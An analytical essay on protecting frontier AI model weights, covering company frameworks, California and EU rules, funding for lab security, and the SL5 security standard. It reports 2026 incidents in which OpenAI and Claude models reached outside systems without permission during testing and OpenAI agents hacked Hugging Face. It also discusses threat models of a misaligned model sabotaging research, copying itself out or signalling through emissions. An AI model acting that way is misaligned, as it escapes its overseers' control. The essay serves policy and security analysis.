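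Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High threshold needs sufficient safeguards before public use, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards, and top management can accept or reject the advice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 version, found that the company had not yet specified what it would do about a model at the Critical level. That gap became urgent in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its rules as its models reached the Critical threshold for hacking.

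In May 2026 OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a chapter on security. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that its controls follow general standards such as ISO 27001. An auditor can check a company against such a standard, but the public cannot learn from a certificate which class of attacker the company could stop.

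### What the law requires

California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they protect unreleased model weights from outsiders and their own staff. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the law sets no minimum level of security, so a company can lower its risk of a violation by promising less.

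The law also requires developers to report certain incidents to the state within 15 days. A theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, which might happen long after the theft or never be traced to it. Anthropic's (2026) June proposal for AI legislation would count any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights, whatever the consequences.

The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice that the EU published in July 2025. A company that signs must state which attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and non-state outside groups. It must also report a serious security breach, such as the exfiltration of weights, within five days. An earlier draft made RAND's SL3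 the minimum, but the final code lets each company define its own security goal. Anthropic signed the code, even though its ASL-3 standard doesn't cover the insiders with the most access.

These rules have created demand for written security plans. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote an example framework that any company may copy, based mainly on the European code. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page describes a separate compliance framework from December 2025 that covers how the company protects its weights. Because Anthropic handles its duties under SB 53 in documents of this kind, it could loosen its scaling policy in February 2026 without changing what it had told California it would do.

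### What incidents changed

In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of its technology from employees' discussions. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. In April, executives told staff and the board about the breach, but not the public or the FBI. No customer information had leaked, and the executives believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

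The New York Times revealed the break-in at OpenAI on 4 July 2024, almost a year after the White House commitments and after RAND had finished its report. Outsiders must therefore have had other reasons for beginning to take the security of model weights seriously, although executives who knew about the break-in may have had it in mind when OpenAI joined the commitments.

The incident led to an argument inside OpenAI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher there, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him but denied that his security concerns were the reason. In June 2024, three weeks before the Times published its story, OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, to its board. It did not present the appointment as a response to the intrusion.

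On 6 March 2024, the US Justice Department announced charges against the Google engineer Linwei Ding. Ding had copied hundreds of confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. He pasted text from the files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building so that he appeared to be at work. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

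Ding did not take model weights, and his files were so small that a limit on outgoing data would hardly have slowed him. His case is a better argument for RAND's later work on protecting know-how than for the measures Anthropic adopted to protect weights. There is no public sign that the case led Google or any AI safety funder to change course, although the prosecution gave people who warned about espionage a documented example.

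The incidents of 2026 had clearer effects. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had accessed outside systems during testing. Anthropic began reviewing its own test records two days later, according to a letter to the company from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Anthropic found that Claude models had also reached real computer systems without permission, and it reported three incidents on 30 July. The earliest happened in April and went undetected for about three months.

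Anthropic had removed the models' safeguards against hacking for these tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), an outside testing partner had misconfigured its environment, which let the models reach the internet. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported another case from its own tests, in which it had intentionally given a Claude model internet access.

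Both companies then changed their practices. Anthropic increased its monitoring, strengthened its training and testing environments, and set requirements for partners that test unreleased models without the usual safeguards. On 18 August OpenAI announced stricter limits on its research systems' network access and permissions. It also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by trial and error, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported. OpenAI later extended monitoring to every use of its new Astra model as an agent, including during training, and prepared recommended security controls for outside testers.

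The companies wrote their early security promises mainly to guard against human thieves. In these incidents the intruder was the company's own model, as in the example Ladish and Heim gave in 2022 of a model inside a software container. Many of the same defences apply, since a network that limits what can leave hinders both a thief and a model. No weights were stolen, so the incidents are better evidence that companies had trouble controlling and monitoring their own systems than that states were stealing models.

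It is harder to show that these incidents changed any funder's priorities. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) mentions that OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, over several days. The hack comes up in a paragraph about a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate it. But Coefficient Giving attributes its faster spending on AI to the possibility that transformative AI will arrive soon and to its preparations for new donors, not to the hack.

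### Copying a model without stealing it

One objection to spending heavily on securing model weights is that it does nothing to stop distillation, where a developer trains a model to imitate another model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

Anthropic has tried to make its models' answers less useful to imitators. The August risk report, as ai.rud.is describes it, defines a successful distillation attack as one that collects about 10,000 or more transcripts and makes the imitator's model noticeably better at coding, hacking or biology tasks. The notes that models write between steps when using software tools are especially valuable for training, so Anthropic has a smaller model paraphrase many of them before customers see them. To test this and a similar defence,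 its researchers trained models on the resulting transcripts. The models learned clearly less about coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as not yet highly robust against deliberate attempts to get round them.

Distillation is a limited substitute for stealing a model's weights. A rival needs a good model of its own and enough computing power to train it, and the resulting imitation may lack some of the original's abilities. The rival also needs access to the original's answers, which companies can restrict. They use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to invited users because of its hacking ability. Such restrictions can fail. In April 2026, contractors at Anthropic's data suppliers exploited a flaw to obtain a key to an earlier restricted model, Mythos Preview. But they could only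 use the model, so Anthropic was able to cut them off within 90 minutes of learning about it, which would have been impossible if they had copied the weights.

Defences against distillation may make weight security more important. Anthropic expects thieves to become more interested in its weights as it checks customers more carefully and makes its answers harder to imitate. Distillation also helped persuade OpenAI to tighten its security. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had accelerated a security overhaul after DeepSeek released a model that January. OpenAI limited which employees could discuss sensitive projects and blocked unapproved internet connections.

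A different objection is that nobody needs to steal a dangerous ability if an open-weight model, which anyone can download, already has it. ai.rud.is describes the freely available GLM 5.3 as being as capable as Mythos 5. If that is true of hacking, securing Mythos 5 protects Anthropic's business more than it protects the public. The European code already allows for this objection by exempting a model from the security commitment if anyone can download a more capable one.

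The best open-weight models are generally still some months behind the leading closed ones. Guarding a closed model's weights can preserve that gap, which gives defenders time to fix software flaws or prepare for new biological threats before everyone has the same tools. The benefit lasts only until open models catch up, and it is largest for unreleased models, which are furthest ahead of anything the public can download.

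A participant in the discussion of Habryka's post suggested that poor security might even have advantages, because a government worried about a foreign company's secret model could steal it and find out whether it was dangerous. The participant called this a terrible way to audit a company, but was unsure that anything better would come along soon. However, the government would also then have the model, and might use it with fewer precautions than the company would.

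Weight security also protects a model from tampering, which neither objection addresses. An attacker who altered a model could make it sabotage its owner's research or serve the attacker's aims while appearing to work normally. The owner would need to prevent this even if rivals had already imitated the model and a free alternative were just as good.

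## Security grants and the phrase "safety and security"

AI companies pay the engineers who guard their model weights, so a charitable funder has little reason to do so. It can do more good by funding work that no single company would pay for, such as research on how attackers might steal a model, or courses for people who may end up at any of several employers. Open Philanthropy has funded both since 2023. But the largest gifts that could have supported such work went to RAND with very few conditions.

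### Gifts that RAND's president could direct

Between April 2023 and May 2025, Open Philanthropy made six gifts totaling $32 million to RAND for work on emerging technology. Jason Matheny, then RAND's president, could spend the money at his discretion.

| Date | Gift | What Matheny used it for |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training, the research fund, RAND's graduate school and a centre for research on China |
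| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training and the research fund |
| July 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| August 2024 | $6 million | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four uses as in October 2023 |

Open Philanthropy reserved none of this money for protecting model weights. The research fund is the most likely to have supported such work. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, it was meant to give policymakers information about "emerging technology and security priorities", which could include stolen weights among many other topics. Neither Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* nor its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* gives the fund's share of the October 2023 and May 2025 gifts. The $6 million in Good Ventures'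 *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* went to a single centre for its general work. The $5 million gift appears in a list of related grants on Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, and notices of later gifts suggest the July date.

According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*, Open Philanthropy had been impressed by Matheny's record at IARPA (a research agency that serves US intelligence), at a think tank and in the White House. Its stated reasons for the gifts had little to do with information security. Luke Muehlhauser, who had co-written the 2019 post on security careers, recommended at least four of the six gifts. He was relying on Matheny's judgement, and in 2023 Matheny co-wrote RAND's interim report on the security of model weights.

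Open Philanthropy later came close to confirming that it had helped pay for that research. In an October 2025 essay, now on Coefficient Giving's website, it listed work it had funded at RAND and at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, including "comprehensive threat modeling for model weight security". That description fits RAND's 2024 report well, though the essay doesn't name the report or give an amount. Only the $18.5 million in gifts made before the final report came out in May 2024 could have contributed.

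Open Philanthropy also recommended $14 million for RAND's work on biosecurity. Matheny could direct that gift too, but it came from a different programme and is not part of the $32 million.

### Small grants with a stated purpose

The clearest grant for lab security went to the University of Oxford. Open Philanthropy, an AI safety funder, recommended $264,666 over two years for a project on "securing advanced AI systems against cyber theft", led by Brianna Rosen and Ciaran Martin at the university's school of government. Martin had been the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Longterm Wiki's *Grant fMMStl4R8m*, a record in an independent database, dates the grant to November 2024.

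In June 2025, Open Philanthropy gave $223,134 to Conjecture, a London AI company, for a four-week bootcamp. According to Good Ventures, the course would teach twenty people cybersecurity topics related to securing advanced AI, at a cost of about $11,000 each. Such a course might help a software engineer move towards security work, but it could not produce the kind of expert Open Philanthropy had looked for in 2018.

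Two smaller grants, $139,228 to Effective Altruism Israel and $42,807 for a Cambridge Boston bootcamp, bring the total to $669,835. That is less than half of the roughly $1.5 million that Open Philanthropy had earlier given for machine learning security research and AI standards.

Some much larger grants paid for work that resembles lab security. The OpenMined Foundation received $10,943,400 over two years for work on secure enclaves, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation*. A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a processor. An outside examiner can use one to test a model without seeing the weights or revealing the test questions to the company. The technique is closely related to confidential computing, which RAND's experts recommended as a protection against theft. The grant may therefore help protect weights one day, although Open Philanthropy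 made it to improve model testing.

Open Philanthropy's *Wavefront Security Cybersecurity Services* records a $206,464 grant to Wavefront Security to offer cheap cybersecurity services to nonprofits. The grant paid for some of the work that Open Philanthropy's vacant security job was supposed to cover. However, the services were for nonprofits, and Open Philanthropy filed the grant under global catastrophic risks in general.

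Titles are a poor guide to what a grant is for. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"* includes ten grants from June 2025, worth $16.3 million together. Three of them have "security" or "cyber" in their titles and account for 73 per cent of the money, but only one of the three, a Conjecture bootcamp that received 1.4 per cent, has the stated purpose of securing AI systems. The largest grant, $8,324,325 for the "AI Security and Stability Program" at CNAS, is for work on AI policy and governance, according to Good Ventures. The third, $3.39 million to the University of California, Berkeley, is for a cyberoffense benchmark, which tests how well AI models can hack.

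### What other funders supported

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, recommended $34.33 million in grants in 2025. Its evaluators estimate how much good each extra dollar would do at each organisation, and Tallinn decides how much to defer to each evaluator. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a main track and two special ones, for fairness and freedom. None of the tracks was for security, but the fund still recommended $1,022,000 for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, nearly three quarters of it from evaluators in the freedom track, and $325,000 for the Centre for AI Security and Access.

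Together these make up 3.9 per cent of the round, but both were for general support, so the recipients could spend the money on any of their work. Other recipients had similar names. The Civic AI Security Program got $600,000 and the Secure AI Project $383,000, also for general support. SecureBio and SecureDNA, which got about $2.25 million between them, work on biological threats. *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area*, which sorted the 89 recipients based on a brief look at their websites, put 86 per cent of the money in AI and 7 per cent in biosecurity.

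AI companies have also put money into a joint fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up with several philanthropists in October 2023. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the same four companies, now manages the fund of more than $10 million. The forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences among the donors. Cybersecurity was one of the main subjects of a call for proposals that, according to the forum, closed in January 2025.

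That December, Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* listed eleven projects, chosen from more than 100 proposals, that would share over $5 million. Morgan State University would compare how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. The University of Illinois would measure the hacking risks of AI agents that can operate a computer. Nemesys Insights would build a benchmark and study how much AI helps people, apparently in attacking industrial control systems. None of the eleven titles mentions protecting weights, which is unsurprising because the companies behind the fund already pay to protect their own and would be reluctant to let a university team test their networks.

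The Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, uses the word "secure" even more broadly. Its *Secure AI Grant* offers $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year for projects in four areas, one of which is neurotechnology, including brain-computer interfaces. Another area, security technologies, covers automated attempts to break AI systems, mathematical proofs that software works as intended, and decentralised cryptographic tools. Security technologies would receive between $1.1 million and $1.4 million a year if Foresight split the money evenly, which it is not obliged to do.

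Foresight's grantees include Mileva Security Labs, OpenMined and Florian Tramèr. Open Philanthropy had supported Tramèr's work on machine learning security years earlier, when he was at Stanford. The institute later said it was changing the programme's focus and would accept only a few exceptional projects in one quarterly round. In 2026, Foresight Institute's *Secure AI* still includes computer security among the subjects it funds.

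The OpenAI Foundation may soon matter more than any of these. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists cybersecurity as one of four subjects for the foundation's AI resilience team, alongside biosecurity, model safety and the effects of AI on young people.

### Calculating security's share

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, a total of $519 million, to what it calls "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding". Fieldbuilding means training people and starting organisations. If all four of the small, specific grants date from those years, security's share of the total is $669,835, or about 0.13 per cent.

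Open Philanthropy gave RAND another $16 million in the same two years. Including all of it raises the share to 3.2 per cent, and adding the June 2025 grants to CNAS and Berkeley raises it further.

| What counts as security | Total | Share of $519 million |
|---|---|---|
| The four specific grants | $0.67 million | 0.13% |
| The specific grants and the RAND gifts | $16.7 million | 3.2% |
| All of these, the CNAS programme and the Berkeley benchmark | $28.4 million | 5.5% |

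The highest figure is more than 40 times the lowest, and none of them is the true share. The first figure leaves out whatever RAND spent on weight security, and the second includes a China research centre and a graduate school as security work. The share would be about 0.4 per cent if a tenth of the RAND money went to weight security, and 1.7 per cent if half did. The grant records don't give the actual fraction, though Matheny may have known it.

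Unpublished grants could matter even more. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* quotes a LessWrong analysis that found $28 million in technical AI safety grants by Open Philanthropy in 2024, 68 per cent of it for evaluations and benchmarks. Open Philanthropy's later figure, $168 million, is six times as large. Part of the difference arises because the larger figure includes fieldbuilding and security, and the funder may have published more grants after the count. But the gap is large enough that it could also include unpublished security grants. One such grant of $5 million would raise the lowest share from 0.13 to 1.1 per cent.

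Open Philanthropy reported in its October 2025 essay that it was also advising more than 20 people who gave significant amounts to AI safety and security. It mostly helped them make their own grants instead of pooling their money, so a security project that one of them supported on its advice might not appear among Open Philanthropy's own grants.

The categories don't match either. Staff who worked on AI governance recommended most of the RAND gifts, and Coefficient Giving's description of the $519 million doesn't mention governance. If the total excludes governance grants, adding the RAND gifts to the security side would count money that the total probably leaves out. The *AI safety funder bulletin* reached a different total for 2025, about $400 million, by adding up 226 published grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general.

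Even an accurate share would be an imperfect measure of priority, because security research can be cheap compared with alignment research, which often requires a lot of computing power. RAND, for example, wrote its influential 2024 report from interviews and published sources. The public record does show that Open Philanthropy did not publish a large, dedicated programme of grants for lab security in these years.

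### How much of the growth went to security?

Coefficient Giving's commitments more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, and it expected them to exceed $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. It announced these figures in *Project Tailwind*, a post dated September that launched its call for founders of AI safety initiatives.

Most of the post's examples are about things other than information security. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, is for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will do mathematically rigorous alignment research. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, got $68 million over three years. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got an initial $10 million for an institute that encourages other mathematicians to work on AI safety. The grant to Redwood Research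 was more than $70 million. These four grants, none of which is for information security as security engineers would define it, come to over $308 million, or nearly a third of the expected total for the year.

Redwood is the hardest to classify. It studies AI control, which means designing precautions that work even if the model tries to get round them. Many of these overlap with defences against human thieves. Coefficient Giving classifies this work under loss of control. Counting it as security instead would add $70 million to the security total, over 100 times as much as the four specific grants combined.

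For lab security, published gifts to RAND fell from $13.5 million in 2024 to $2.5 million in 2025, while the total rose. This is weak evidence of declining interest, because much is unpublished and little is known about what RAND did with the money. But there is no sign that security caused the total to grow. The clearest new commitment to security came in 2026, when Coefficient Giving reserved the first cohort of its incubator for AI security.

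### "AI safety and security"

Open Philanthropy began to use the phrase "AI safety and security" before it had much security work to report. Its *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* praised mentorship programmes for producing "some of the top technical talent in AI safety and security". It listed interpretability (finding out how a model works inside), evaluations and loss of control as examples of what their graduates worked on.

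The 2 October 2025 essay *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* uses the phrase in its title. It describes nine successes from the previous ten years of grantmaking, grouped under visibility, safeguards and capacity. The visibility group covers tests of dangerous abilities, Epoch's data, and a Georgetown centre's maps of the AI industry. The safeguards are Redwood's research, tools from the company Theorem for proving that AI-written code is correct, and work at CNAS and RAND. The capacity group includes scholarships, a research training programme and introductory courses.

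Only the CNAS and RAND example concerns weight protection, and the same sentence also covers controls built into AI chips. A more generous count could include Theorem, because code with fewer mistakes is harder to attack, and perhaps Redwood and the hacking tests, for a total of up to four out of nine. Under either count, the examples show less of a security programme than the word "security" in the title suggests.

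In the companion essay *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen, two of the funder's leaders, list four kinds of technical research on safeguards that they find valuable. The fourth is "information security measures for preventing unintended proliferation of dangerous AI systems". They say they have funded some of the research on the list but don't specify which. They list defences against users who trick a model into misbehaving as a separate item, so they distinguish lab security from machine learning security.

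Elsewhere in the essay, Berger and Oehlsen use "safety and security" as one name for the whole field. They write that Open Philanthropy started supporting AI safety and security in 2015, when those fields were "nascent". Computer security was decades old by then, so the statement makes sense only if "security" means something like preventing disasters caused by AI, in which case it adds little to "safety".

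Neither essay explains the choice of words, but politics may have played a part. Berger and Oehlsen wanted work on AI risk to remain bipartisan and thought it was a mistake to associate "safety" with one party. The other essay mentions that some conservative groups could do useful work on AI policy but might not suit Good Ventures as a donor. The word "security" is more likely to appeal to such groups and to people who work on national defence. This is a guess, and the simpler explanation, that the funder had come to care more about hacking and theft, could also be true.

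On 15 October 2025, less than two weeks after the essay, Open Philanthropy renamed the programme from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI", which left out the phrase "safety and security". According to Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025), it wanted to correct misconceptions and reflect the full scope of its work, most of which still aimed to prevent catastrophes.

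### The British institute's new name

The British government had gone further than Open Philanthropy that February, replacing "safety" with "security" instead of using both words. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, would become the AI Security Institute. He also listed subjects that the institute would not cover.

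The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

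Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, in a statement published as UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle repeated that the name suited the priorities the team had always had. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) gave the chair of a parliamentary committee two further reasons for the name: the public expected such a body to deal with security risks, and AI systems had clearly improved over the previous 18 months at the abilities most relevant to national security.

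None of these reasons concerns model theft. Kyle used "security" to mean the security of the country and its citizens, and the institute could do everything on his list without examining how any company protects its model weights. But he named the National Cyber Security Centre and a government laboratory for AI security research as partners, so the institute had access to people who knew about this kind of security.

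Some journalists saw the change as a retreat from safety, as in the headline of Meyer (2025), *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*. But Meyer also recalls that the government founded the institute to tackle "security risks", including AI-made weapons and the loss of control over a superintelligent system, which supports Kyle's claim of continuity. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* noted that Britain had just refused to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI at a summit in Paris, and inferred that the government was moving towards the American preference for light regulation.

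That inference about the government's general direction is reasonable, but *Computing* overstated the change when it reported that the institute would stop focusing on the risks of AI. Kyle warned in his letter that dangers might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. By October 2025, Open Philanthropy had reported that research on AI control, which addresses the danger from the models themselves, was taking place at the renamed institute.

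Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, objected to what the government might do in the name of security. Her *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* focused on the UK institute's partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. She argued that hackers can exploit weaknesses in the most advanced AI models and that adversaries can extract sensitive data used to train them, so armed forces that adopted such models could make their countries less secure. She welcomed signs that the UK institute might investigate these risks, but feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would allow systems to be approved before they were ready.

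Khlaaf wanted evaluators to be independent of industry partnerships. She had some grounds for concern, because the government's announcement also introduced an agreement with Anthropic to look for uses of AI in public services. The government signed that agreement through a different unit, but Anthropic is one of the companies whose models the institute tests. Khlaaf came closer than anyone else in the argument over the name to information security in the engineer's sense, because she asked whether an attacker could break into the AI systems themselves.

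## The Security Level 5 standard

In March 2025, the SL5 Task Force, a group in the United States, began working to turn RAND's highest security level, Security Level 5 (SL5), into requirements that AI companies could meet by 2028 or 2029. SL5 is meant to stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states. The task force wanted companies to be able to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding they needed it, but didn't ask them to adopt all the requirements at once.

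The Task Force began as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank that brings technologists and policymakers together. Its leaders were Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, and Lisa Thiergart, a former MIRI researcher who had founded a technical governance team there. Yudkowsky had asked for guards, vetting and isolated machines in a document he wrote at MIRI in 2017, and eight years later Thiergart was working out how to put these measures in place.

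### Who takes part and who pays

In a May talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) put the group at about 40 people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* puts it at about 50, and by March 2026 more than 100 people had taken part. People from government and executives from AI companies, chip makers and data centres advise on direction. Engineers and researchers write and test the requirements in five working groups, which cover machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel.

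*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first version of the standard, thanks the security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA. It also thanks Jarrah Bloomfield, now at Anthropic, whose name is on 80,000 Hours' 2023 review of security careers. The acknowledgments don't imply that any of these people endorses the whole document.

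The Institute for Security and Technology started the Task Force "with support from Coefficient Giving", according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), which gives no amount. The published total for lab security grants therefore probably leaves out one of the most ambitious projects in the field. Longview Philanthropy, Microsoft and Meta also gave money to the institute in 2025, but that money may have gone to other work, such as protecting schools from ransomware. Foresight Institute's profile *Lisa Thiergart* lists the Task Force under "AI for Security" for 2026 but doesn't mention a payment.

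The group began as a project inside a nonprofit. *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research training programme MATS, describes Thiergart as founder and chief executive of Security Level 5, an "AI Security Tech Lab". MATS also lists her post at the institute as a previous job, which suggests that the group and the institute have separated. There is no public statement of whether the lab is now a company or a nonprofit, or of who funds it.

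### Filling in NIST's blanks

Thiergart and her co-authors wrote the standard as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security rules, or "controls", that high-security organisations widely use. Many controls contain blanks, because a hospital and a weapons laboratory need different versions of the same rule. An overlay fills in the blanks for one kind of organisation and adds guidance.

| What NIST's control covers | How the SL5 overlay completes it |
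|---|---|
| Using diverse technologies for chosen components | At least two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between sites |
| Limiting who may enter a facility without an escort | Only staff with the highest level of vetting |
| Removing cameras, microphones and similar devices from chosen areas | All such devices, from every room that handles protected information |
| Making chosen devices prove their identity before they connect | The AI chips that process the most sensitive weights |

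An overlay shows a company that already follows NIST's catalogue exactly what it would have to add. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a separate study of gaps in existing rules, also recommends starting from NIST's controls until a standard for AI data centres exists.

Version 0.1 has 43 controls in ten families, but not all of this is new. For ten of the controls, the guidance is mostly to apply NIST's existing advice on supply chains. The Task Force plans to build the full standard on IL6, which the *SL5 Control Catalog* describes as the US Defense Department's standard for cloud companies that handle secret information. A company would need most of IL6's controls as well, though the Task Force has not yet published a detailed comparison of the two sets.

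The first version of the standard covers only measures that take years to prepare. Engineers can install a software update in a week, but they can't add a protective circuit to a finished chip, and moving the walls of a completed data centre is expensive. A company that doesn't talk to chip makers until it has a dangerous model will have to use whatever chips they already sell.

The Task Force mainly has in mind a company close to automating AI research. Such a company might earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could tolerate isolation that would make a public chatbot unusable. Thiergart argued in her talk that these companies would need strong security even if China had equally good models. When two rivals are nearly level and their models are speeding up research, each has more reason to sabotage the other, and a company that loses a few weeks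 might never catch up.

The standard also treats a misaligned model as a possible insider that might sabotage research or copy itself out. Many defences against spies would hinder such a model too, but the first version has no measures specific to this threat. Thiergart doesn't think anyone could contain a superintelligent system indefinitely, but she hopes strong containment would give people time to find better solutions.

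### Rooms, chips, people and cables

Any computer that can reach protected information must be in a "Red Zone", a room that meets some of the US intelligence agencies' rules for handling their most sensitive secrets. Its walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, and it has no windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through pairs of interlocking doors, which stop an intruder from slipping in behind an employee.

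Shielding keeps outside spies from reading the electromagnetic signals that computers give off. Racks that process the most sensitive weights need their own shielding of 100 decibels, which cuts a signal's power to one ten-billionth. Thiergart and her co-authors say this shielding also guards against an advanced model, which might vary its computer's emissions to send messages. They haven't settled whether the racks need the full 100 decibels.

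The hardware controls deal with an attacker who has already taken over a server. In an ordinary AI server, a general-purpose processor called the host manages the specialised AI chips, and someone who controls the host may be able to read the chips' memory. Under the standard, each AI chip would block the host from reading its memory, decrypt the weights internally, run only approved code and encrypt the results before returning them. The links between chips would carry only encrypted data, and a chip might erase its secrets if somebody tried to open it.

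A foreign state could also get a spy hired or bribe someone who already has access. The Task Force therefore sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a background questionnaire modelled on the one for US government clearances, and the top two levels add interviews with the employee and their references. The company repeats its checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Nobody may single-handedly carry out a critical operation on the weights, and at least one of the two people who approve it must be from the highest level.

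A state could also intercept traffic on the cables between buildings. Each link uses two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a secret flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Traffic from the most sensitive systems, though encrypted, must also run through cables protected by hardened conduits and alarms.

None of these measures would stop an attack hidden in the outside data a company uses to train its models. The standard requires the company to hold all outside data in a separate area until the data has been screened for poisoned examples and hidden instructions. But Thiergart and her co-authors acknowledge that the best available screening can't reliably catch a sophisticated attacker, so this part of lab security depends on progress in machine learning security. They ask companies to pay for research.

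### The weight enclave and the pace of research

The standard would disconnect a company's whole development network from the internet and further isolate the most sensitive weights in "weight enclaves". Each enclave is in a single building and contains only systems that need direct access to the weights, such as those that train or run the model. Everything else, including the experiments that AI models design and carry out, stays on the wider development network.

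Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, as in RAND's SL4. The limit works only if the weights are much larger than the results researchers need to take out. At 100 kilobytes a second, copying two terabytes of weights would take about 230 days. The same rate could carry the output of 500 copies of a model, each writing 50 tokens a second at four bytes a token. If a company ran 10,000 copies as automated researchers and wanted everything they wrote, it would need two megabytes a second, and a thief could copy the weights at that rate in less than 12 days.

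The company could reduce the traffic by deleting the models' intermediate reasoning, combining results inside the enclave, or sending out only brief plans for less capable models to carry out. These methods keep the weights secure, but researchers outside would see less of what the models had done. That could seriously hinder people checking whether the models are trustworthy, unless they did that work inside the enclave.

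Work inside an enclave would be slower. Researchers who study how a model works often run a line of code, look at the result and then decide what to try next. The standard bans this interactive coding in an enclave, where all code must first pass tests and receive a cryptographic signature. It also forbids direct network links between enclaves, so a company that trained one model across several of them would have to carry large updates between them on encrypted drives. Thiergart and her co-authors suggest that some kinds of training might work with one such exchange a day, but they call this speculative and accept that distributed training may be infeasible.

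Researchers could work faster on the wider network, where they may run experimental code in confined environments before a full human review. But they would still be in Red Zones, without phones or other wireless devices. In these rooms, anyone below the highest sensitivity level needs a constant escort who is at that level. The Task Force describes that level as being for custodians of the weights, which suggests a small group. Either many ordinary researchers would need the strictest vetting, or the custodians would spend much of their time escorting them.

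Nobody has published a measurement of how much SL5 would slow a company down. According to MATS, the Task Force is recruiting people to test how productive researchers are on an isolated network. Anthropic has built prototypes for the same purpose. Until there are results, any claim that SL5 is practical or that it would cripple research is mostly guesswork.

### Presented, but not adopted

On 22 July 2026, Thiergart presented the standard at an online workshop on AI data centres. The agenda (NIST, 2026) also lists a talk by Jair Aguirre of RAND called "RAND SL3 Standard". On the second day, Luis Cosio of the Task Force presented AI705, which adapts the intelligence agencies' building rules for AI data centres.

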